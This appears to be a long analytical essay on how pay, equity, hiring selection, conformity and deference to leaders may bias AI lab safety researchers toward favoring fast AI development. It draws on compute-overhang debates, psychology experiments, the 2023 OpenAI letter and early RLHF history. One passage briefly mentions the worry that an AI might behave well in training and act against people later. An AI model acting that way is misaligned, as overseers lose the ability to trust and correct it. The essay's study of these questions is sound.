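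Ngo's other objection concerns a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms fast enough to cause runaway progress without new chips. He doesn't expect this, but Christiano and several other people in AI safety take it seriously. If they are right, Ngo argues, all the work justified by reducing the hardware overhang has been moving the world directly toward the singularity. Marks agreed, and wrote that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect."

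This is too large a concession, because a software takeoff still depends on chips. The AIs doing the research need compute both to think and to run experiments. The defender in the comments argued that such a takeoff would be slower with less hardware, which would be valuable, although one has to weigh that against the downside of an earlier start. They mentioned a half-joking proposal to "cull the GPUs" for the same purpose.

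In the model in *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, the growth rate of software efficiency equals research effort divided by a difficulty term, which rises as software improves and the easy ideas run out. Cutting compute reduces research effort and so slows that growth. The authors think a real tenfold cut would probably slow takeoff somewhat more than their model estimates, since some new capabilities may require restarting from scratch, which takes far longer when compute is short.

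The effect could be very large. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Forethought applies this to a proposed deal between the United States and China that would pause software progress from about 2030 while the supply of chips kept growing. If the deal collapsed in 2033, with a hundred times more compute in the world, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks.

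The overhang argument still holds in principle if software drives the takeoff, but the history of the last few years supports it less well. A critic replied to the defender that such a takeoff will more likely than not begin before labs have used up the spare compute, and probably within two or three years, during the steepest part of the growth in hardware investment. On this view, the attempts to use up the overhang were "approximately pessimally timed" because they helped set off the boom in chips without leaving time for it to level off. A toy model from 2023, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI*, had shown the same pattern. Raising investment earlier does not change the maximum speed of takeoff if investment reaches its ceiling first, but it makes takeoff significantly faster if takeoff begins before then.

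Forethought's example also suggests that if a large stock of chips makes takeoff dangerous, governments could limit the number of chips. Using them up sooner is better only if nobody can slow their production, and neither Altman in his sentence nor Christiano in his post argues for that premise.

### Who gave the numbers

The argument is coherent, and Ngo's objections don't show otherwise. But whether it favors speed depends on how fast compute grows, how quickly late starters catch up and how much more a late month is worth than an early one. With reasonable values for these, it can come out for or against speed. Ngo complains that the argument is unfalsifiable because people can always imagine a world worse than this one. The complaint is fair when they leave out the numbers, as they usually did.

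Christiano is the exception. When Ngo asked in the comments for a write-up of the best version of the argument, so that he wouldn't face a different one each time, the best the defender could suggest was Christiano's posts and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The commenter who expected a steeper boom after a later start said it would be nice to quantify the argument, and admitted that some values would change their conclusion.

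Christiano's own conclusion, published a few months after Altman's post, depended on when the acceleration happened. He thought that if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and a larger number of worse computers, the risk today would be lower. Further growth would have been prohibitively expensive, and an intelligence explosion might have gone several times more slowly. By 2023, society was putting much more effort into adapting to AI, and labs were already on course to scale up by five more orders of magnitude. He still leaned toward thinking that better language model agents were good for safety, partly because people can follow their steps, but he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding them up as a safety strategy. He now thought acceleration in general was "negative in expectation."

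## How pay, standing and daily work shift beliefs

The overhang argument can favor speed or caution depending on a few uncertain numbers, so a person's conclusion depends largely on which numbers they find plausible. Psychologists and economists have studied how someone's position influences that kind of judgment. They usually assign people to sides at random and then pay them for accuracy. The two groups start with the same views on average, so a difference that appears afterward must come from the assignment.

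### Experiments with assigned sides

In the best-known of these experiments, two people play the plaintiff and the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997, *Creating Convergence*). Both players read the same 27 pages of testimony and background, then guess how much a judge who read those pages awarded. A close guess earns money or points toward a course grade. Over a series of experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

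Babcock and colleagues ran one version with 98 business students. In the 26 pairs that negotiated as usual, the plaintiff's guess of the judge's award was on average about $21,800 higher than the defendant's. The actual award was $30,560. About a third of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour, even though delay cost both players money. In the other 23 pairs, both players first listed the weaknesses of their own case. Their guesses differed by only about $4,700 on average, and all but one pair settled. The players could see the evidence against them from the start, but had given it too little weight. In earlier work, just telling people about the bias did not help, because they expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune.

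The bias also depends on when people learn their side. In a 1995 version, some players learned their side before reading the case and others only afterward. Those who knew first made more partisan estimates and settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found the same pattern, but much weaker. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) estimated the effect on predictions of the award at 0.93 standard deviations in the original and 0.39 in the replication. Hippel and Hoeppner call their replication a success, although their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, leaned toward no effect on settlement. The bias is probably real but about half as large as the first experiments suggested.

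In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) report a similar bias outside the laboratory, among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. They attribute it to people evaluating the evidence selectively.

Auditors, unlike lawyers, have a legal duty to be impartial. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five ambiguous cases to 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm. Half read that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time, and the second 21 percent. The difference is small, but it came only from a statement in the instructions, and these auditors had reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed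 a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias." *More Than a Feelin'*, a law journal article, describes a similar result for forensic psychologists, who gave defendants higher risk scores if they believed the prosecution had hired them.

Moore and colleagues ran another experiment, with 112 members of the public, to find out whether people believe such judgments. Half played agents who advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. Each agent then gave a valuation that only the experimenters saw, and earned a bonus for coming close to the valuation of a panel of experts, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.1 million, but it was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

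The agents' pay scheme made no significant difference to their bias. Even agents on a fixed fee of $9, whose pay didn't depend on the price, leaned toward their client. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a partisan influenced private beliefs more than money did. But the sums were a few dollars, and each pay scheme had fewer than 20 agents, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from large sums. It does suggest that giving away equity would not fully remove a safety researcher's bias toward their lab.

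Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether the bias also appears among skilled competitive debaters. At four international tournaments, 473 debaters learned 15 minutes before the start which side they would argue. After preparing, each side gave more credence to the factual claims that helped it, and the two sides' estimates of how likely those claims were to be true differed by 7 percentage points. The sides also differed by 6 points in how confident they were that their side would win in the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. Their donations to related charities hardly differed.

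Neither an hour of hearing the other side nor raising the prize for an accurate answer from 5 to 50 euros clearly narrowed these gaps. Most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts as less experienced ones, but just as much in their confidence. The tournament judges, who knew debating well, predicted the bias reasonably accurately, so a community can be aware of this bias and still have it. Overall, the effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies.

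### From debaters to AI researchers

Nobody has run such an experiment at an AI lab, which would mean hiring safety researchers by lottery, so applying the results to labs takes some guesswork. Researchers spend years in their role rather than minutes, and they have far more at stake than a debater. They also rarely get a judge's figure to compare their beliefs with. But they have time to think and can read critics, and some of their colleagues disagree with the company.

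The effect probably depends on what the job involves. A safety researcher who writes policy papers for a lab, recruits for it or defends its strategy to worried friends is often arguing for a side, like a debater. One who spends the year studying the inside of a model may do little of this. It should also matter whether someone formed a view on racing before applying. A person who first studies the arguments as an employee is closer to the players who knew their side before they read the case file.

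A shift of a few points in each belief can change a researcher's conclusion, because an argument for speed usually has several premises. The claim that a lab needs to be at the frontier had four. If a researcher gives each an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is 41 percent. Adding 3.5 points to each, half of the debaters' gap on factual claims, raises it to 49 percent. Adding the full 7 points raises it to 57 percent, so the researcher would think the argument more likely right than wrong without having made a large error on any one premise.

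### What a lab researcher stands to gain

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculated from the company's prospectus that employee options and restricted stock were worth $232.5 billion at that price, or about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. That is about 220 years of pay at a $200,000-a-year job elsewhere.

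The average overstates what a typical employee will receive. It doesn't subtract taxes or the price that option holders must pay for their shares, and early employees and executives presumably hold much more than recent hires. It also isn't specific to safety researchers. Still, it gives an idea of how much an employee's wealth depends on how well the company does. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $88.30 two days later. On paper, that drop cost the average employee about $12 million.

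OpenAI is still private, but its staff have been able to sell shares. A Chinese article, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), reports that employees sold $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025, when investors valued the company at $500 billion. It also reports that by August 2026 the valuation was $852 billion, and OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more from current and former staff. Wheatley's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) reports that the company had already filed confidentially for a stock listing in June.

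Owning shares gives people a different interest from earning a salary. A lab could agree to a two-year pause and keep paying its researchers, but the pause would probably lower the value of their shares. Some staff have chosen to keep their shares. In an earlier 2026 offer, Anthropic employees sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some were waiting for the listing. Insiders usually have to wait after a listing before they can sell, and The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering longer waits than usual.

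Money could also have the opposite effect, because an employee who has sold enough shares to live on can argue with the boss or quit without worrying about losing a salary. Palazzolo raised this possibility on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* If many safety researchers cash out over the next year or two and still hold the same views about speed, that would be some evidence that pay doesn't explain those views.

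Some people have already given up a great deal by leaving a lab. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a small theory nonprofit. Jacob Hilton, who had worked at OpenAI on WebGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, later joined him there. In *What just happened?*, Ngo gives Christiano only limited credit for later moving into government, because he was exchanging one kind of power for another. That objection hardly applies to his earlier move to a small theory group. Christiano also continued to defend his work on RLHF after he left OpenAI, when his salary no longer depended on it. This counts against explaining his views by pay alone, though people also defend their past choices for other reasons, and leaving a company doesn't necessarily end one's financial interest in it.

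Labs offer researchers much besides money. Ngo writes that money, prestige and proximity to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and he suspects that most earlier recruits cared less about prestige than he did. Labs also have models that nobody outside can use. Chen and colleagues, for example, could not have trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 if they had worked at a university. Many safety researchers trained in machine learning and like it, so a pause in training large models would take away some of the work they enjoy most.

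### Gao's list

In August 2026 Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that thinking about safety at the labs is "extremely distorted" and listed several ways in which this happens:

- People have an incentive to work on capabilities, or on things that are useful for capabilities or can go into the product.
- If a method already works, they have an incentive not to think too hard about how it might eventually fail.
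- They come to see it as good for the company to go faster and win. Gao thinks Anthropic is especially bad in this respect.
- They trust what they can see much more than abstract arguments.
- They easily end up justifying everything as a tiny change to something big, instead of trying anything ambitious.
- They overestimate the value of what people know inside labs and the irrelevance of work outside them.

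Gao suggested looking at the mistakes typical lab employees make in their predictions. They often expect less capabilities progress and fewer frightening alignment failures than actually occur, and Gao did not think this was a coincidence.

Gao's claim is testimony from a well-placed observer, but Gao did not publish a set of forecasts or compare lab staff with similar people elsewhere. Several readers asked for concrete examples, and one commenter pointed out that plenty of people outside the labs also underestimated capabilities. To check the claim, someone would need to collect dated predictions from both groups and score them.

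If Gao is right that researchers underestimate both capabilities and failures, the pattern fits a wish to feel that there is still time, since weaker models and milder failures make it easier to justify continuing. It fits less well with merely wanting to believe in their product, which would lead them to overestimate its capabilities. The pattern also fits ordinary caution about dramatic predictions, which people can have regardless of their pay.

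Another reply quoted Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, on how access to secret information affects officials. He said they soon stop learning from anyone without a clearance, because they keep wondering what that person would say if they knew the secrets, and that officials take two or three years to discover how limited and unreliable the secret information is. Someone with experience of the labs said the description was accurate and that most lab employees have been there for less time than that.

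### No credit for steps not taken

Incentives also influence which researchers the field notices and pays. Kulveit gives an example from his group, ACS. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed ways to get more out of existing language models, such as giving them a scratchpad for reasoning and building better software around them. These looked like easy ways to increase capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. Both ideas have since become standard.

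Kulveit concludes that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken." If the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money. Ngo mentions a similar case. As he understands it, a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to reason in steps) more than a year before it became mainstream, but did not publicize it widely for fear of speeding up AI.

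Funders have a practical reason to favor published papers, because they usually can't check a claim that someone thought of an important technique and kept it to themselves. Researchers who publish can use the paper to get grants and hire students, who learn what kind of work leads to a career. A group that kept the same idea quiet has nothing to show for it in its next application. Over several years, the field will contain more and more people who publish such ideas, even if no individual has changed their mind about whether publishing them is wise.

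Kulveit notes that Daniel Kokotajlo became well known for his integrity after joining OpenAI, leaving it and warning the public about the risks. In Kulveit's view, Kokotajlo would have had trouble getting noticed if he had seen the problem earlier and never joined.

Critics of the labs have incentives too, as Ngo's readers pointed out to him. Criticism of the labs is popular where he and Gao publish, and one reader worried that Gao's post told that audience what it wanted to hear. Gao agreed that the community has its own distortions, roughly in the opposite direction, but still considered it much closer to sane. The debating experiments apply here too. Someone known for attacking the labs earns much less than lab staff but also has a side to argue, and can persuade themselves in the same way.

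One commenter doubted that people are so easily swayed, telling Kulveit that he could very likely earn ten times as much in a capabilities job but valued not dying "a lot more than a few million dollars". Kulveit replied that some people can resist like this, and guessed that he knew tens of them. He thinks most people find it too hard to keep giving up money and status, and that cleverer people only find cleverer justifications for giving in.

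### Selection or change of belief

If most safety researchers at a lab favor faster AI development, they may have changed their minds after joining, or the lab may have hired people who already thought that way. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose 1,000 people have trained in AI safety, and 300 of them favor faster development. If half of those 300 join a lab, but only a tenth of the other 700 do, the lab gets 150 people who favor speed and 70 who have doubts. Its safety staff are then 68 percent in favor, compared with 30 percent of everyone who trained. If 30 percent of the doubters and 10 percent of the others then leave each year, the share in favor rises to 78 percent after two years, even though nobody has changed their mind.

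Because the experiments assign sides at random, they exclude this possibility and show that a role can change beliefs. They can't show how much of the difference between lab researchers and others arose that way. Ngo describes both processes in his own case. He says prestige drew him to OpenAI, and he thinks the social dynamics of working at a lab then warped people's reasoning further.

Selection doesn't always favor enthusiasm for AI. A safety researcher at DeepMind, defending colleagues in another online discussion, said that many had entered the field because arguments about AI risk convinced them, and that people who only wanted enjoyable machine learning work could easily find it elsewhere. People also leave without changing their minds about the arguments. When Irving explained why he joined the UK's AI Security Institute, he wrote that he still thought the arguments for safety work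 at labs were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day."

Selection and persuasion can each produce a lopsided majority, so they are equally serious problems for an outsider who counts how many lab researchers support a policy. The difference matters more to someone deciding whether to take a job at a lab. They can expect to keep their views if selection explains most of the pattern, but if the job changes people's views, they should expect theirs to change too, probably without noticing.

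A survey could help separate the effect of working at a lab from selection at hiring. It would ask people for their views on fast AI development when they receive a job offer from a lab and again a year or two later, then compare those who accepted with those who declined. The two groups would still differ in ways the survey missed. But if they began with similar views and only the new employees became more favorable to fast development, selection at hiring would be a much less convincing explanation.

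## How agreement with a leader forms

Pay and hiring could tilt a lab's staff toward speed on their own, but chief executives also express opinions, and people who depend on them have reasons to agree. This agreement can build up without anyone lying. For example, an employee hears the boss argue that going faster is safer and briefly wonders whether the boss means it. The doubt is unpleasant, because taking it seriously would mean confronting the boss or working for someone they don't trust, so the employee drops it and says nothing at the next meeting. A colleague with the same doubt notices that nobody else seems troubled. The boss hears no objection and becomes surer of the argument.

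The evidence is good for some of these steps and limited for others. The first step happens in private, and the best account of it at a lab comes from someone who says he did it.

### Ngo and Altman's case for speed

Ngo remembers Altman arguing in person, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would help with a compute overhang. Altman made a similar case in OpenAI's February 2023 post. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI then, did not challenge the argument. In *What just happened?* he writes that he flinched away from the possibility of "no longer taking his claims at face value." He thinks others at OpenAI, and in the wider alignment community, were also far too accepting.

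Part of Ngo's explanation is Altman's manner. People used to say that Steve Jobs had a reality distortion field, and Ngo says Altman has an "earnestness field." Altman's intonation and body language strongly suggest sincerity, and he does enough things out of nerdy enthusiasm that people can easily explain away whatever doesn't fit. Ngo thinks this is also why so many people turn sharply against Altman on fairly little concrete evidence of misbehavior. When they catch someone who seems so earnest in even a minor lie, they lose their trust in him at once.

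Ngo's view changed when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. He concluded that Altman had been "lying about his motivations." He was shocked that the plans contradicted the argument more than he had been able to imagine.

News reports support the claim about Altman's plans. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that he had been seeking billions of dollars in the Middle East for a chip venture, and in January 2024 that he wanted to build a network of chip factories. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the project might require $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Altman later denied ever saying he was raising $7 trillion, but he had written publicly that February that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centers than people were planning to build. He gave economic competitiveness as a reason and did not mention an overhang.

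More chips make an overhang worse, so the plans conflict with the argument. It is less clear that they show Altman was lying. He may have changed his mind after ChatGPT, when demand for chips soared. He may also have believed the argument without giving it much weight, as people often do with a point that supports what they already want. Ngo's inference about motives requires knowing what Altman thought, but the public record is enough to show that worry about an overhang did not stop him from seeking more chips.

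Leo Gao, who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, instead remembers arguing at the time that this was "obviously a terrible idea," and saying "i told you so" when OpenAI's heavy investment in chips came to light. Both accounts are memories several years old. People tend to remember having been right, so Ngo's embarrassing memory is probably more reliable. Still, Gao was working at OpenAI in 2026, so at least one person could disagree with the argument and keep their job.

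### What people say in front of a group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each participant sat in a group of actors who, on certain rounds, all gave the same wrong answer. Participants followed the group on about 37 percent of those rounds, though people judging the lines alone almost never got them wrong. About a quarter of participants never followed the group. When one actor gave the right answer, participants made about a quarter as many errors.

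The 37 percent rate does not hold in all periods and cultures. In a 1996 meta-analysis of 133 such experiments from 17 countries, Rod Bond and Peter Smith found that conformity in American studies had fallen since the 1950s and was higher in countries with more collectivist cultures.

Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader of the University of Bern repeated Asch's conformity experiment more recently. Paying people for correct answers lowered the error rate only from 33 percent to 25 percent, though the researchers had expected it to eliminate the effect. They also tested political statements, which are closer to an argument for building AI quickly because nobody can check them by measuring. PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023) reports that conformity on those statements averaged 38 percent.

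Asch's participants conformed much less when they could write their answers down privately, so evidently many of them still believed what they saw. The groups also consisted of strangers with no power over one another. *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) studied groups that included a manager. Three workers performed a task, and the manager decided which of them would get the higher of two payments. Everyone had already stated opinions on four topics in art and public policy that were irrelevant to the task.

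In one version, the workers learned the manager's opinion and could change their own before the manager saw it, and a majority did. In another version, payments were random, so agreeing with the manager could not bring a reward. Some workers still moved toward the manager's opinion, but far less. Robin and colleagues conclude that most of the conformity was strategic.

Workers who performed worse moved their opinions further toward their managers', apparently to make up for it, and workers moved less on questions they cared about. Most managers rewarded the best performer, but they also tended to reward agreement, especially on heavily debated topics. When the experimenters tied managers' pay to the workers' output, managers gave more weight to performance, but the workers flattered them just as much.

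Those workers knew what they were doing, but Ngo describes something less deliberate, in which the doubt never becomes a clear thought. Neither experiment tested for that. The closest evidence is Moore and colleagues' experiment with company valuations, in which agents favored their client even in estimates the client would never see. Robin and colleagues also cite brain research suggesting that disagreeing with a group feels like a kind of punishment. This makes it plausible that people would learn to avoid having doubts as well as voicing them, but it falls far short of showing that researchers at OpenAI did so.

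### Mistaking silence for support

People who keep quiet about a leader also mislead each other. *We Don't Like Domineering Bosses*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes research in which Emily Reit and Deborah Gruenfeld asked more than 160 people about a domineering person they worked with. Respondents thought their coworkers respected this person more than they themselves did. They also deferred more when they thought others respected the person, even after accounting for their own respect and fear. A team can therefore defer to a leader partly because each member overestimates how much the others respect that leader.

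*The problem of graceful deference*, a 2025 essay, describes people who defer to others and then make up reasons because they would be embarrassed to admit they were deferring. The author was working on decision theory in 2016, and he wishes that, if asked why, he would have said it was mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on it. Yudkowsky is one of the founders of AI safety, and the author still considers him the field's best strategic thinker. But he believes that deference to Yudkowsky led people to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build the technology.

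His remedy is for people to say when they are deferring, so that listeners can examine one person's opinion instead of an apparent consensus. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, objected in the comments that people who planned to spend their careers on it could have studied these questions themselves. Dai said that he had argued publicly against several of Yudkowsky's mistakes, which had looked obvious at the time. This consensus formed without a chief executive or stock options, so employers can't be blamed for all agreement of this kind.

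### What agreement does to the leader

In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) studied how flattery and agreement from managers and board members affect chief executives. According to Social Science Space, colleagues and close subordinates admitted to an average of 3.64 statements over 12 months that slightly exaggerated the chief executive's insight into strategy. That is fewer than one every three months, though people presumably don't remember or admit to all of them.

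Roberto (2012) explains that flattery raised chief executives' confidence in themselves, and that the more confident ones were less likely to change strategy when performance fell. Flattery had no direct link to company performance. Henretty (2012), in *Mirror, mirror*, reports that heavily flattered chief executives of underperforming companies were up to 64 percent more likely to lose their jobs. The research is observational, so part of the association between flattery and confidence could arise because confident executives attract more flattery.

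In the companies that Park and colleagues studied, poor results eventually exposed a bad strategy. A lab leader who is wrong about whether speed makes AI safer may still see revenue, investment and model quality rise. Evidence that the strategy should change could come very late, and until then the good results would bring the leader more praise.

Research on charisma could help test Ngo's claim about earnestness, but researchers have had trouble defining charisma. In a 2013 review, Daan van Knippenberg and Sim Sitkin argued that the usual questionnaires mix up what leaders do with the effects they have on followers. If leaders count as charismatic because they inspire followers, it is circular to conclude that charismatic leaders inspire people. John Antonakis and colleagues avoided this problem in a field experiment published in 2022. Temporary workers heard either an ordinary speech or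 one written with specific rhetorical techniques, and those who heard the second produced about 17 percent more.

That is a large effect for one speech, but it is an effect on how hard people worked, not on whether they believed a doubtful claim. Ngo's account of Altman's manner is still one colleague's observation.

### The theory of yes men

A leader who wants the truth can still end up with flatterers. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how this can happen when a firm has to rely on a supervisor's subjective judgment of employees' work. The blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the basic model, in which a boss wants to know some number X, such as the best value for part of a design. An employee can investigate and produce an estimate, S, which is more accurate the harder they work. The boss already has a rougher estimate, B.

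If nobody will ever learn the true answer to a question, a boss can judge an employee's effort only by comparing the employee's estimate with the boss's own. Rewarding employees for being close encourages them to work, because both estimates tend to be near the truth. But it also rewards them for finding out what the boss thinks and reporting something similar, which tells the boss nothing new. The true answers to most business questions emerge eventually. The question of whether a lab's speed made the world safer fits the model much better, because nobody can observe what would have happened at a different speed.

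Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay in order to keep employees honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Their result weakens the claim that yes men are inevitable, but it helps less in a lab whose staff seek promotion, interesting projects and the leader's good opinion, because contracts don't cover most of these rewards.

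In the basic model, a boss should hide B until the reports are in. *Why Yes Men* points out that real bosses usually make their opinions clear, and suggests they do so because they have bosses too. A manager whose staff disagree looks incompetent to the people above. Even a chief executive has to impress investors and customers. Altman had published his view of the overhang on OpenAI's website, where the staff could read it.

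A simplified version shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a leader puts the chance that speed helps at 80 percent, while the researchers' own evidence points to 40 percent. Each researcher dislikes being inaccurate and dislikes disagreeing with the leader, to the same degree. They choose the report *r* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

(*r* − 40)² + (*r* − 80)²

If ten researchers each report the midpoint, 60 percent, their average is also 60 percent. Averaging cancels errors that go in different directions, but these errors all go toward the leader's view.

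Averaging their own estimates with the leader's also makes the researchers' reports look more trustworthy than they are. If their private estimates vary around 40 with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the leader's estimate is 80, their reports vary around 60 with a standard deviation of only 5. To anyone who reads all ten reports, the researchers seem to have reached much the same conclusion independently.

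A vote would be worse. All ten researchers privately think that speed probably doesn't help, but because they report 60 percent, all ten would vote that it probably does. They would vote the same way if, instead of equal weight, they gave agreement just over a quarter of the total weight, since their reports would still be above 50 percent. Now suppose the leader treats each yes as independent evidence that is twice as likely if speed helps as if it doesn't. The leader's odds would double ten times, from 4 to 1 to 4,096 to 1. That is a rise from 80 percent to more than 99.9 percent, even though all ten researchers privately disagreed.

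A leader who knew the exact weights could work backward from the submitted 60 percent to 40 percent. But researchers who believed the figure was 60 percent, and did not care about the leader's approval, would submit the same number.

### The letter of November 2023

The most visible show of support for a lab leader came after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the following Monday night, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned as CEO within days.

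With more than nine in ten employees on the list, it is tempting to take the letter as proof either that Altman had earned his staff's trust or that he had them under his spell. But people had several other reasons to sign:

- **A pending share sale.** Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to survive the company's collapse.
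- **Fear of losing the company.** Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, so employees could threaten to leave at little risk, and many may have thought that Altman's return was the only way to keep their teams together.
- **The board's silence.** The directors gave the staff no examples of what Altman had done. Someone with no strong opinion of him could reasonably think that they had handled the dismissal badly.

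Employees also faced pressure to sign. One told Business Insider that longtime staff, who had the most money at stake, drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that many employees were afraid to go against him. She had lost the dispute and had her own decision to defend, but the phone calls alone would have made it hard to delay or refuse. By Monday afternoon, anyone who decided not to sign would be joining a small and conspicuous minority.

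One could infer little from a name on the list. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed three days after he voted, as a director, to remove Altman. He wrote on Monday that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company. He may have changed his mind about Altman over the weekend, but fear that OpenAI would fall apart explains his signature just as well.

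The letter also wasn't about the speed of AI development, so a researcher who rejected all of Altman's arguments for speed could still have signed it to save a safety team. The share sale and the late-night calls suggest that money and pressure mattered, but they don't show how many people would have signed anyway. It would help to have a list of when each person signed and how much stock they held. If recent recruits with almost no equity signed as quickly as the veterans, the share sale would look much less important.

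### Resistance from the middle

Agreement with a leader can form without the leader demanding it or even wanting it. The former DeepMind employee who described the scripted answer about science fiction joined the company's communications and policy staff in 2018. They write that the early resistance to discussing AI safety "did not come from the top of the organization" but from middle layers that controlled external communications and knew too little about the technology to see that AGI might arrive soon or might not be safe by default.

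The former employee recalls a working rule that people should attract either positive attention or none. Anyone who caused a controversy could expect a stern email or a meeting put on their calendar, followed by closer monitoring. A manager whose job was to prevent bad headlines had good reason to stop a researcher from talking about extinction, whatever the manager or the founders thought about the dangers of AI. Researchers who met only the manager could easily have assumed that the founders agreed.

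Former OpenAI staff describe a similar filter in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. One remembers an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts and mostly raised concerns about how they would look. Researchers who expected a refusal wondered why they should start the project. Another said there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. These are anonymous recollections from people who left, but the effect they describe would be hard for even a chief executive who approved every safety paper they received to notice, because they wouldn't see the papers researchers decided not to write.

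According to the DeepMind account, safety work there became easier as public opinion shifted, supporting it became good for a person's standing, and respected researchers such as Irving arrived. Concern for status had kept people quiet, but now it encouraged them to speak. It did less for cooperation between companies, because distrust of other labs was the default at DeepMind and echoing it was socially safer than proposing to work with them on safety. The former employee declined to go into detail about this, explaining that their communications training and instincts about risk "run too deep even now."

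## Checking the record at OpenAI and DeepMind

Projects leave dated papers, products and sometimes a written defense, though nobody can recover a researcher's private doubts years later. Anyone can use this record to compare the safety reason people gave at the time with what they built and what followed, and to see whether they revised the reason after learning the results. If a person published a reason before taking a job, they did not invent it to justify the job. A bad result by itself proves little about motivated reasoning, because sensible decisions sometimes turn out badly.

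The models in this record are old, and anyone can now download far stronger ones for free. The results below are relevant to how people reasoned at the time, not to what AI can do today.

### Early work on human feedback

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, dates his first post on RLHF to 2015, two years before he started full-time at OpenAI. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it toward the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and an AI might behave well in training and act against people later. But most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human judgments were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. He wanted to build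 the basic version so that people would start working on the fixes.

The first big result came in 2017 from a joint OpenAI and DeepMind project. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one they preferred. A second network, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the robot then practiced whatever the reward model scored highly. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices. Christiano had considered using simulated judgments, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing.

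More ambitious methods were supposed to follow. Irving favored debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Christiano favored iterated amplification, which breaks a hard question into parts that a person with AI help can handle. He hoped to have human feedback working on language models by mid-2018 and a first version of amplification by the end of the year. Irving's team finished its first language model project in 2019, and Christiano says both of his dates were about 2.5 times too optimistic. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, he adds that he expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was off by a factor of roughly 100.

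Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done almost the same projects. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on supervising AI at OpenAI, and says neither went very far. That is a fair criticism of the results, but it doesn't show that the safety reason was a rationalization. Christiano had published that reason before OpenAI paid him a salary, and he has since spent years on theory. His forecast was wrong, though, and the commercially useful step came long before the steps that were supposed to justify it.

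### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's first GPT model was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Sutskever. Amodei then pushed to scale it up by training larger models on more data with more chips, and argued that alignment research needed stronger models. The safety researchers were divided over this strategy. As Ngo understands it, Irving supported it and Christiano opposed it internally.

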